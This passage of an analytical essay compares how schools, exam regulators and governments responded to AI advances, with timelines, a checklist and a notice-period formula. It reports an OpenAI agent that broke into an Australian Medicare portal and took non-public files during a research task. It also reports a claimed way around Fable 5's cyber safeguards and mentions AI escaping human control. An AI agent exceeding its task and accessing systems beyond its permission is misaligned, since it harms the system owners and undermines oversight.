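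In 2020 ministers got around the division of powers between themselves and Ofqual, England's exam regulator. Ofqual's chief regulator had advised that replacement grades would require Ofqual to depart from its own rules and would conflict with its legal objectives. Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, therefore used a power in a 2009 law to direct Ofqual to take account of government policy. Ministers rarely use this power, but it let them settle the conflict in 13 days, when it could have delayed the grades for months.

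Dividing responsibility between bodies does not always cause delay, even in normal times. In the computer science case, two of the four boards wanted to count the task in 2018, and Ofqual overruled them. The law required Ofqual to consult first, but the consultation took less than four weeks. The education department also opened its main consultation on GCSE content, *Education for all* (Department for Education, 2026), on the same day that Ofqual opened its consultation on assessment, so the two bodies can work in parallel when they plan to.

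American instructors are the clearest evidence against the idea that divided authority explains the delays. Many could change their own grading without asking a regulator, and most still changed little. Divided authority seems to matter most when people disagree about the problem and nobody who can overrule the others has a strong reason to do so.

### Not knowing what AI will do next

People who are unsure how a technology will develop should prefer responses they can easily reverse. A syllabus policy is one such response, because an instructor can rewrite it next term. Light suggests that instructors may be unsure whether AI will become a normal professional tool that students should learn to use, or will undermine the skills that courses teach. In *Study of 31,000 syllabi probes ‘how instructors regulate AI’*, Greenfield (2026) attributes the easing of course rules since spring 2023 to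 professors learning how different uses of AI affected students. Those effects would have been hard to know in January 2023.

Teachers also have little reason to spend a summer rewriting assignments when it is hard to tell whether the new ones work. SUNY New Paltz's *Assessment in the Age of AI* summarises interviews with 20 teachers at an Australian university, whose experience suggested that every solution had drawbacks and that no one could reliably test the results.

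Uncertainty about AI explains why universities kept revising what students could do with it, but not why they left so much of the grade to unsupervised work. An essay handwritten in class is as secure against next year's chatbot as against this year's, as long as students can't use a device. Uncertainty also didn't stop institutions from acting in March 2020, when nobody knew how long schools would stay closed.

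### Whether it made sense to wait

Some of the fastest responses did not last. New York City dropped its block, many instructors in Texas relaxed their strict early rules, and Ofqual abandoned its grading model less than a week after results came out. An institution that waited until 2025 could have written one good rule and spared its staff from learning three bad ones. Light accepts part of this argument, saying that waiting to see what works is rational for each individual, though it may be slow collectively. Each instructor would rather copy a tested assignment than invent one, but someone has to invent and test it first.

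Not all early rules failed. JCQ's spring 2023 guidance is still in use, probably because it mostly restated old rules and did not depend on a particular product or website. Most of the early rules that failed were attempts to keep AI away from students altogether.

Waiting also helps only if someone uses the time to prepare. After the first exam cancellation, the government refused to plan for a second, then cancelled exams again in January 2021. The Canary reports that the Institute for Government, a British think tank, called this refusal the "most unforgivable aspect" of ministers' handling of schools during the pandemic. Exam boards that kept their coursework after 2023 without testing whether teachers could spot AI-written essays made a similar, smaller mistake.

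In the computer science case, Ofqual considered letting the task count in summer 2018 and then checking how well the boards had caught cheating. It decided against waiting because, if the boards had missed a lot, it could not have corrected the unfair grades afterwards, and teachers would not have known the rules for 2019 until the school year had started. By the same reasoning, waiting made sense for detailed rules on which uses of AI to allow, since a department could fix those the next term, but it made less sense for coursework that counted towards a final grade.

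### A checklist for predicting the delay

These questions come from a handful of cases, mostly in England and the United States, so they will fit those cases better than new ones. The time limits are approximate.

1. **Can people carry on as before?** If they can't, expect a decision within days or weeks, even without a plan. If they can, expect only cheap steps at first.
2. **Can officials prove that the old method is failing?** Leaked answers on a public website led to action within months. Suspicion about essays written at home did not.
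3. **Does the response block or remove something, or does it build a replacement?** A block can take days and a removal a few months. A replacement for a national qualification usually takes years.
4. **Who can overrule the others, and what must they do first?** Add the time for any consultation the law requires. If nobody can overrule the rest, add the time it will take them to agree.
5. **When does the next course start, and how long does it last?** A lasting change usually has to wait for both, unless officials are willing to change the rules for students partway through.
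6. **Will the response still work if AI improves?** If not, expect people to delay it or to revise it soon afterwards.

| Expect | When | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks | People can't carry on, or the step is cheap and one body can take it alone | Cancelling England's exams; blocking ChatGPT in New York |
| Months | Officials can prove the failure and only need to remove something | Computer science coursework |
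| Years | The old method still runs and the response needs a replacement | New computer science exams |

A-level history coursework could belong in either of the last two rows. If Ofqual only stopped counting it, as it did in autumn 2020, the change could take a few months. If Ofqual wants students to keep writing a long essay under conditions that guard against AI use, exam boards will have to design the task and schools will have to prepare for it, so the first grades would be years away.

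## Testing the pattern on governments and AI regulators

The checklist comes entirely from education, so it may not fit bodies that can give orders to an AI company. Governments have now responded to enough AI events with known dates to test it roughly. In several cases, officials restricted a product within days or weeks under existing laws, while the European Union's new AI law took 44 months to become enforceable. Some governments also received a private warning before the public found out, which schools never got with ChatGPT.

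### The argument for expecting delay

The case for expecting AI regulators to be as slow as schools and exam boards has three premises:

1. Education was slow because of lasting features of institutions, and not because of anything peculiar to essays or to 2022.
2. The bodies that oversee AI share those features.
3. Later AI advances will reach the public at least as fast as ChatGPT did.

If all three are true, oversight of later advances will also be late unless officials hear about them beforehand. "Late" here means that a binding rule or a change in practice comes after the ability is widely available.

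The exam system that took years to deal with coursework cancelled its 2020 exams within days, so the claim about lasting features needs a condition. Regulators might be similarly slow when the old arrangements still run, nobody can prove that they are failing, and someone has to build the replacement. Much of AI oversight fits that description. For example, if a new model makes banks easier to hack, inspectors can keep using their usual methods until someone hacks a bank.

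The claim about speed depends on what AI companies choose to do. OpenAI made ChatGPT available to the public at launch. A company can instead give a new model to a few dozen organisations first, and release it to the public later or in a weaker form. This can delay wide access without preventing it, because competitors are still free to release their own models.

Most of the disagreement is about whether regulators resemble schools. Regulators have far fewer organisations to deal with. New York's schools could block ChatGPT only on their own devices and networks, while a national regulator can order the company to stop. Regulators should also know more about AI. Britain has a government institute that tests advanced models, whereas most American instructors had never used an AI writing tool by spring 2023. Ministers also respond sooner to a threat to the banking system than to a student suspected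 of cheating on an essay.

These are good objections, but they mostly concern noticing a problem and deciding to act. After that, a regulator often has a harder job than a school. A lecturer can move an essay into an exam hall without proving anything about ChatGPT, but a regulator who wants to fine an AI company needs a law that covers the case, evidence that will hold up in court, and often the agreement of several other bodies. High stakes can make agreement harder because they give companies more reason to lobby.

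If regulators follow the pattern seen in education, they will impose easy restrictions within weeks, take years to make new binding rules, and struggle to show afterwards that anyone is safer. A new binding law within months of an advance, or a measured fall in harm, would count against the pattern.

### Italy's four-week block

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against ChatGPT over a privacy problem. On 20 March 2023 it received a report of a data breach affecting users' conversations and subscribers' payment information, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. Its president signed an urgent order ten days later, and the authority announced the block on 31 March, 121 days after ChatGPT's release. The full board ratified the order on 8 April, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023).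 A university committee that meets once a term has no equivalent way to act before it meets.

Italy's order against OpenAI relied on an existing power in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and took effect as soon as the company received it. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that OpenAI then cut off its Italian users itself. On 11 April the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, set conditions and gave OpenAI until the end of the month to meet them. Access returned on 28 April, four weeks after the block began. New York City's block on ChatGPT in schools was a similar emergency step but lasted 135 days.

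Italy's lag is 121 days from ChatGPT's release but only ten from the breach report. The shorter figure is fairer because the Garante was responding to how OpenAI handled personal data, not to what ChatGPT could write. The Garante intervened again at the start of 2025, when it restricted two Chinese companies' use of Italians' data in the chatbot DeepSeek, which had gained millions of downloads within days (Garante, 2026).

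The penalty took much longer. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million on 2 November 2024, 19 months after the block. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) heard OpenAI's challenge and annulled the fine on 18 March 2026. According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, the court ruled only on jurisdiction and never examined whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) counts the fine as Europe's only one of its kind. Italy blocked ChatGPT in ten days, but three years later it still had no court ruling on whether its complaints were justified.

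### The AI Act's 44 months

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, mainly to regulate particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications. That draft had no rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and include the models behind ChatGPT. Governments had begun discussing such rules before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but the chatbot's success made them one of the main disputes over the Act.

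EU negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act on 9 December 2023, 374 days after ChatGPT's release. That was quick, since only half of the education systems in the OECD's comparison had published guidance by about then, and guidance is much easier to produce than a law. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for makers of general-purpose models applied a year later. The Commission could not enforce those duties until 2 August 2026, 1,341 days after the release, and this is the date to compare with other binding rules.

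Lawmakers thus took 20 months to finish the law and then allowed two more years before enforcement, so more than half of the delay was deliberate. Companies needed time to learn what the law required, and the Commission needed time to hire people who could judge a model. England's exam system builds in a similar wait between approving a course and examining the first students. The two years before enforcement are still part of the lag, and AI companies released several generations of models during them.

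A new law may take longer than 44 months, because the Commission had already proposed the Act 19 months before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. More than five years passed between the proposal and enforcement. A government that starts drafting after an advance will not have that head start, so it would need a much simpler law or a much faster parliament to match 44 months. After four months of enforcement, it is too early to judge whether the Act has changed what companies do.

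### What governments and banks did about Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company gave selected organisations the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems, and that many of its partners had already used it for several weeks. According to Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun dismissed the reaction as "drama" and argued that smaller or cheaper models could do similar things.

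Governments had some warning about Mythos. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that Anthropic said it had briefed senior US officials before the launch. Britain's AI Security Institute also got early access to test the model. US officials heard about Mythos because Anthropic chose to tell them, even though their government had recently tried to declare the company a supply chain risk in a dispute over a military contract.

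The first official response came the same day, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, who chaired the Federal Reserve, warned the heads of five large banks in person. This was easier to arrange because, as Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported, many of the executives were already in Washington for an industry meeting. The warning produced no rules, written record or public statement, according to a law student's article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*.

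British officials moved more slowly but put something in writing. On 13 April, Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks* (2026) reported that the Bank would raise Mythos with financial firms within two weeks. On 22 April, an industry group the Bank convenes called the sector "prepared", according to Bloomberg Government's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). It is hard to see how the group could have known this, since CMS's *AI and cyber risk* (2026) reports that only around 40 organisations, most of them American, had access to Mythos because the White House had asked Anthropic not to share it more widely.

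Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom* (2026) dates the first British guidance to 15 May, 38 days after the announcement. In it, the Bank of England, the Treasury and the financial regulator, the FCA, told firms to fix flaws faster, more often and at greater scale, but said they did not intend to introduce new expectations. England's exam boards did much the same in March 2023, when they applied their existing malpractice rules to ChatGPT. The financial authorities were about three times as fast, but both groups could move quickly because the binding rules already existed.

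The American rules came later and required less of AI companies. President Donald Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June, told officials to design a voluntary scheme. Developers could give the government access to a powerful model up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. The order expressly ruled out using this part to create a compulsory licence. An earlier draft had set this period at 90 days, but the White House dropped it after industry complaints, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) gives the scheme's deadline as 1 August, which was almost eight weeks after Anthropic's public release.

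Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Bessent on 3 June that officials had "merely convened a meeting" and asked for access to the model, while the administration cut the staff who help banks with cybersecurity. Her charge was slightly out of date, because the previous day's order had required the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days, but that deadline also fell after the public release. The European Commission did not yet have enforcement powers over general-purpose models and confirmed an agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos only on 1 June, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

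The organisations with access to Mythos changed their practice much faster than officials wrote rules. Wall Street banks had started testing it within a week of the announcement, Insurance Journal reported. By 2 June the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced that about 150 more organisations would join. Few teachers changed that quickly after ChatGPT's release. Unlike a lecturer worried about essays, the partners had specialist staff, a tool that did much of the searching, and results they could count. Anthropic wrote that checking, disclosing and patching the flaws had become the bottleneck, so the 10,000 flaws found are evidence that the partners changed their practice, but not that the flaws were brought under effective control.

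On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Fable 5, to the public. The model blocked cybersecurity requests and sent them to a weaker model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Three days later the US government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and the new version of Mythos. Anthropic switched both off for every customer because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic, which wanted to restore access, wrote that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed that officials had learned of a way around the safeguards, but it considered the flaws found that way minor and thought other public models could find them too.

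The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that Anthropic had promised to look for and report security risks and to work with officials on how it released future models. The Commerce Department kept the right to restore the controls. Much as in Italy's block, the government acted quickly under an existing law and lifted its order once the company had made commitments. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. These actions make it harder to accept the claim in CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule*, written about the June executive order, that concern over Mythos had barely changed the administration's approach. By July officials were influencing who got new models and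 when, although no new law required companies to cooperate.

Advance warning did not prevent the dispute over Fable 5. By Anthropic's account, US officials had helped test its safeguards in the weeks before launch, yet the government objected three days after the launch. The two sides had evidently not agreed beforehand what kind of weakness would justify stopping the release.

How much notice governments had depends on whether the public release on 9 June made the dangerous ability widely available. If it did, they had the 63 days since the April announcement, plus any earlier notice from private briefings. If Fable 5's block worked, the public did not get the ability that day. Anthropic predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have comparable models within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. That would give defenders roughly eight to 14 months from April.

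### How Australia learned of the Medicare breach

The longest delay in the Australian case came before the government knew about the breach. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent, an AI system carrying out a task on its own, was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent was an internal system without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It retrieved both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026).

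*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) gives an unusually exact timeline, drawn from emails and text messages released by the Australian government. OpenAI's security staff had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September they emailed a public tip-off address at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff there found the email almost 36 hours later, were repairing the system by 14 September and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

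| Part of the delay | Days |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI documenting it | Up to 54 |
| From then until OpenAI emailed the agency | At least 29 |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 |
| Total | 92 |

OpenAI therefore accounted for 83 of the 92 days. Services Australia was not especially quick to read its email, but it started repairs within four days of an unexpected message, much sooner than a university that waits for its next committee meeting would have acted. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that by 24 September Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late notice. Three other government systems might also have been affected.

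OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient-level records or personal information, so the direct harm was probably small. A more destructive agent could have done a lot of damage in 83 days. Watching for product launches would not have helped, because the agent was not a public product.

The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review. It also plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. That would bring the bill to parliament about six to 18 months after the breach, and enforcement would presumably start later.

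### The warning about cryptography

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies wrote that they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took this as a strong sign that a collapse of encryption was not imminent.

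US agencies had published their own warnings on 2 December, but these did not quite agree, which could have left system administrators unsure how much to worry. The National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, but in a joint notice, it and two other federal bodies said they had found no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

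This is the clearest case of officials learning about a dangerous ability before the public could use it. The companies are withholding exactly when they made the discoveries, perhaps for good security reasons. Outsiders therefore have only the companies' word for "promptly" and can't tell how early officials learned of the ability or how long the government took to respond.

The government's standards agency, NIST, also had newer encryption standards ready, based on different mathematics, so officials could urge everyone to switch without designing anything. But Anthropic and OpenAI, which know more about the weaknesses than almost anyone, don't expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027. Organisations with older equipment and fewer engineers will probably take longer.

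### Which cases fit the education pattern

The table applies the five stages of response to the cases with a usable starting date. That excludes the cryptography case.

| Case and starting date | Emergency restriction | First rule | Binding rule | Practice change | Effective control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, from the breach report | 10 days | 10 days | 10 days, under existing law | By 39 days, at OpenAI | Not shown |
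| EU AI Act, from ChatGPT's release | None | 610 days | 1,341 days | Too early to judge | Too early to judge |
| United States, from the Mythos announcement | 66 days | 56 days | No lasting rule for AI companies | Within weeks, among Anthropic's partners | Not shown |
| United Kingdom, from the Mythos announcement | None | 38 days | 38 days, through existing rules | Not shown | Not shown |
| Australia, from OpenAI's email | 4 days, to repair the portal | Not shown | Bill planned for 2027 | Not shown | Not shown |

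In all three cases here, officials acted quickly when an existing rule covered the problem and slowly when they needed a new one. The AI Act fits this pattern best. Italy's block also fits, since an easy restriction came quickly, while the penalty took years and then failed in court. Britain's statement on Mythos closely resembles the exam boards' first guidance.

Anthropic's partners do not fit the pattern, because they changed their practice before anyone wrote a rule for them. The cryptography case does not fit at the noticing stage, because officials noticed before the public did. The Medicare case fits only if OpenAI counts as part of the oversight system. Education bodies noticed ChatGPT quickly but acted slowly, whereas Australian officials learned of the breach nearly three months late and then acted within days.

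The assumption that regulators share the features of schools is about half right. It holds for making new binding rules, but not for noticing AI advances or issuing emergency orders. Regulators can be much better or much worse than schools at noticing, depending on what a company tells them, and their emergency orders can reach the product itself. A forecaster should therefore not apply the universities' nine months to an AI regulator. The order of the stages and the long wait for a new rule with penalties are safer to transfer.

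### How famous cases bias the test

These cases are not a representative sample, because how long a regulator or government took to respond affects whether its case becomes well known. Italy's is well known because its regulator blocked ChatGPT. No other EU country's regulator did so that spring, so in a dataset of all of them almost every observation would be censored, meaning that no block had happened by the time the data ended. Using Italy to estimate how quickly regulators restrict AI would introduce the same kind of bias as using only the nine universities that wrote rules in January 2023 to estimate how quickly universities did so.

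Other cases become famous because something went wrong. The Medicare breach made news partly because the warning came so late, and an incident that a company reported the next morning might have attracted little attention. This makes oversight look slower than it is. But the breaches that nobody has found yet, which will have the longest lags, are missing from the record. Other cases may be missing because a government received a warning, quietly fixed the flaw and never told anyone.

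The cases are not independent either. Except for the brief DeepSeek example, every case that describes a company's conduct involves Anthropic or OpenAI, and two cases involve the US government. Three of the five main cases also date from 2026, so governments have had only months to reach the later stages, compared with four years for schools. A "not shown" for Mythos should therefore carry less weight than a "not shown" for A-level coursework.

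A fairer test would choose the institutions before looking at what they did. A researcher could list the main financial regulator in every G20 country, search each one's website for guidance on Mythos published by 9 June 2026, and include those that had published none in the calculation. If most had published nothing, Britain's 38 days, like Aarhus University's 34, would be an accurate record of one of the fastest responses.

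## Calculating how much warning oversight would need

An institution that hears about a new AI ability early can do some of its work before the public gets the ability. A simple formula gives the delay that remains:

unprotected time = response lag − notice period

If the notice period is longer than the lag, the unprotected time is zero. An authority that needs 100 days to respond and gets 40 days' notice leaves people exposed for 60 days.

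How much warning oversight would need depends heavily on the type of response, as three lags from the education record show. New York City confirmed its block on ChatGPT about five weeks after the release. England's exam boards took 118 days to publish guidance, or 147 by their joint council's later date. The table uses 147 to be cautious. Ofqual, the exams regulator, took 39 months to demand stronger checks on coursework.

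| Response | No notice | Two months' notice | One year's notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's block | 5 weeks | None | None |
| Exam boards' first guidance | 147 days | 86 days | None |
| Ofqual's demand for stronger checks | 39 months | 37 months | 27 months |

Two months' warning is realistic, since governments had about that long between the announcement of Mythos and the public release of a similar model. It would have covered all of New York's delay but only 5% of Ofqual's, and even then Ofqual was only asking for plans. Students will receive the first A-level grades under new coursework rules in summer 2029 at the earliest, so even a year's warning would have left a gap of more than five and a half years.

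### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that an institution starts work on the day it hears the news, which universities did not do in 2022. Sharples published his warning about AI-written essays 197 days before ChatGPT came out. That is longer than every lag recorded in the study of 500 universities, so those that issued rules by May 2023 could have had them ready on release day if they had started work when the warning appeared. None of the 500 had a ChatGPT policy a month after the release. Anthropic's partners, by contrast, used their early access to Mythos at once. A forecaster should count only the days when somebody with the power to act is likely to be working on the problem.

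A zero in the table can also be misleading. With two months' notice, New York could have blocked ChatGPT before its release, but students would still have used it at home. The best lag to use in the formula is the time until effective control, but nobody knows that yet for most of the education responses.

A subtler mistake is to put averages into the formula. Suppose a regulator is equally likely to need two months or ten, and always gets six months' notice. The average lag is six months, so the formula gives an unprotected time of zero. But the regulator would finish four months late half the time, and finishing early the other half doesn't make up for it, so the average unprotected time is two months. When the lag and the notice period are close, uncertainty about them adds to the expected unprotected time.

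### How many organisations would be ready in time

A warning often has to reach hundreds of separate organisations, such as banks, hospitals or power companies, that each write their own rules. The universities' record is a better guide to how quickly such a group would respond than to how quickly a single regulator would, since a regulator can act alone and sometimes within days. The table uses the time since ChatGPT's release as a stand-in for advance warning. The figures for the first four months come from the website study. Later figures assume that each month about 10% of the universities still without a rule issued one, and the brackets show the results for 5% and 15%.

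| Notice | Share of the 500 universities that would have a first rule |
|---|---|
| One month | 0% |
| Two months | 2% |
| Three months | 7% |
| Four months | 16% |
| Six months | About 32% (28–36%) |
| Nine months | About 50% (38–61%) |
| One year | About 63% (47–76%) |

One month's notice would be too short for any university to make a rule, because even the fastest took 34 days. Two months would be enough for 2% of universities, and four months for only 16%.

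President Trump's June 2026 order allows the government up to 30 days' early access to a model, down from 90 in an earlier draft. If organisations moved at the universities' pace, none would have a rule after 30 days and about 7% would after 90. The comparison is loose. The public would normally get the model later than the partners, which adds to the notice, but these were some of the world's most famous universities, and American colleges in general were much slower.

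### Converting a delay into AI progress

Five months is a short time in the life of an exam system but a long time in AI. One way to convert a delay is to ask how much cheaper an existing ability becomes while the institution is responding. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. They work with Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The cost fell about 13-fold a year, so for a delay of 147 days the sum is:

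13^(147/365) ≈ 2.8

At today's rate of decline, the price of a given level of AI performance would have fallen to just over a third of its starting level in the time the exam boards took to issue their guidance.

The other way is to ask how much harder the work AI can do has become. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, measures difficulty by the time a human expert would need for a task, not the time the AI takes, as explained in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It gives models software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, fits a curve to each model's success rate, and finds the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. For GPT-5, that length was about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

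Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the most recent published doubling time for this length, about four months, and reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially when METR updated its results on 20 November. METR (2026) put the doubling time at about seven months over the longer period from 2019 to 2025. At the four-month rate, the length would double 1.2 times in 147 days, growing about 2.3-fold.

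| Delay | Fall in cost, at 13-fold a year | Growth in task length, doubling every four months | Growth in task length, doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks (New York's block) | 1.3-fold | 1.2-fold | 1.1-fold |
| 147 days (exam boards' guidance) | 2.8-fold | 2.3-fold | 1.6-fold |
| Nine months (estimate for a typical top university) | 6.8-fold | 4.8-fold | 2.4-fold |

Falling costs correspond roughly to a jump in access, and the ability to complete longer tasks corresponds to a jump in capability. By the time an institution has spent nine months writing a rule, it may therefore face many more users and a model that the rule does not describe.

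### How far to trust the conversions

The 13-fold figure is an average, and a new ability gets cheaper much faster than an old one. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a given score falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge extra for a new level of performance until competitors catch up. At these rates, the cost would fall 5.7-fold in 147 days for an ability that has just appeared and 1.9-fold for one that is two years old. Overseers mostly worry about new abilities, so the 2.8-fold estimate is probably too low for them.

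Prices look much steadier when measured by other methods. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) adjusted about 21,000 posted prices from 86 providers for the quality of the models. The resulting index fell by about half in a year, or only 1.3-fold over 147 days. The price per completed task had stopped falling, because newer models produce far more text as they reason through a problem. Zhu's figures are better for a business estimating its bill. The cheapest available route matters more for misuse, since a criminal does not have to pay the average price, but a criminal also needs a completed task and not just a test score.

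Measurements of task length are also unreliable for long tasks. METR warned on its page in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. As of January, it had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) illustrates how this affects forecasts. In January 2026 the best measured model could do tasks of about five hours, and Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated that a new model, released two and a half months after the previous leader, could do tasks of about 12 hours. But the margin of error ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the improvement could have been anywhere from negligible to very large.

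The conversion uses only the growth rate, which is more certain than the lengths themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But plausible errors in the human times could shift the lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

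The same multiple of task length can represent different amounts of progress, though. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) re-estimated the lengths from 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people half an hour were only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but difficulty rose steadily beyond half an hour. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

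There is also a large gap between AI's performance on tests and in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google had published about AI use inside their own companies. One extrapolation estimated that the best models in September 2026 would complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time, which is 133 times the length of about 12 minutes implied by OpenAI's data. The exact ratio means little, because Naam had to estimate the METR figures from a different index and some of the jobs staff gave the AI may have been impossible. But METR's update also found AI weaker at judgement than at coding. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of the designs useful. A rule about AI-written code will probably go out of date faster than a rule about AI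 that makes decisions.

These disagreements are tolerable over five months, but over several years they make the calculation useless. Over Ofqual's 39 months, a 13-fold yearly fall in cost compounds to about 4,200-fold, although in Roodman and Bye's data the rate slows for any given level of performance. Task length would grow about 48-fold if it doubled every seven months and about 860-fold if it doubled every four. AI that started with five-hour tasks would end up doing tasks that take a person six weeks of work at the slower rate, or more than two years at the faster one.

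The trend could also change. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicted that the recent fast growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending much of their computing power on reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. Progress could also speed up, since METR found in November that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. METR's account of that update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The conversions are useful for delays of up to about a year. For longer delays, it is safer to assume that several generations of models will pass and that nobody knows what the last will be able to do.

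### The adaptation buffer

When the strongest models first gain a dangerous ability, most people cannot yet use it. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the interval before the ability spreads an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. During that time, society knows what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare. Toner proposes preparing in this way instead of trying to keep such models indefinitely from people who would misuse them.

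Toner distinguishes the frontier, meaning the most advanced models at a given moment, from a fixed ability, such as helping a beginner hack a power grid. Training a frontier model keeps getting more expensive, so only a few companies can do it and a government can watch them. But the cost of matching last year's frontier model keeps falling, so a government that wanted to restrict a fixed ability forever would have to watch more and more people with smaller and smaller computers. Toner compares this to a nuclear weapon needing less uranium each year, until the authorities had to monitor anyone with a large enough plot of land.

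A company can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of the ability, for instance by keeping a model private. Researchers can lengthen it by forecasting the ability earlier, so that preparation can begin before anyone has built the model. Toner's examples of preparation include helping power and water companies improve their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment. These all take much longer than writing a page of guidance.

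The buffer is close to the notice period in the formula, but an institution gets the full buffer only if somebody tells it on the first day. OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. A similar delay in reporting a dangerous ability would use up nearly half of a six-month buffer before officials had started work.

Current estimates put the buffer at roughly a year or less. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models, which anyone can download, trailed the frontier by a year or less even when running on a single consumer graphics card. Toner had written of "a couple of years" between needing a world-class computing cluster and needing only a gaming chip. For Mythos, Anthropic predicted six to 12 months from June 2026. Epoch AI's estimate is based on general tests of knowledge and reasoning and on users' ratings, so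 the gap for hacking or biology could be longer or shorter.

A buffer of six to 12 months, if fully used, would have given the exam boards enough time to issue their guidance. If large organisations moved at the universities' pace, between a third and two-thirds of them would have a first rule by the end of the buffer. The same buffer would have covered less than a third of the time Ofqual took to ask for stronger checks.

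Toner acknowledges that the strategy could fail if several threats arrived at once, or if someone found a technique that suddenly made models people have already downloaded much better at hacking. In the second case there would be no buffer. Toner also does not expect adaptation to work as well against AI systems that escape human control.

### Whether slow adoption gives society time

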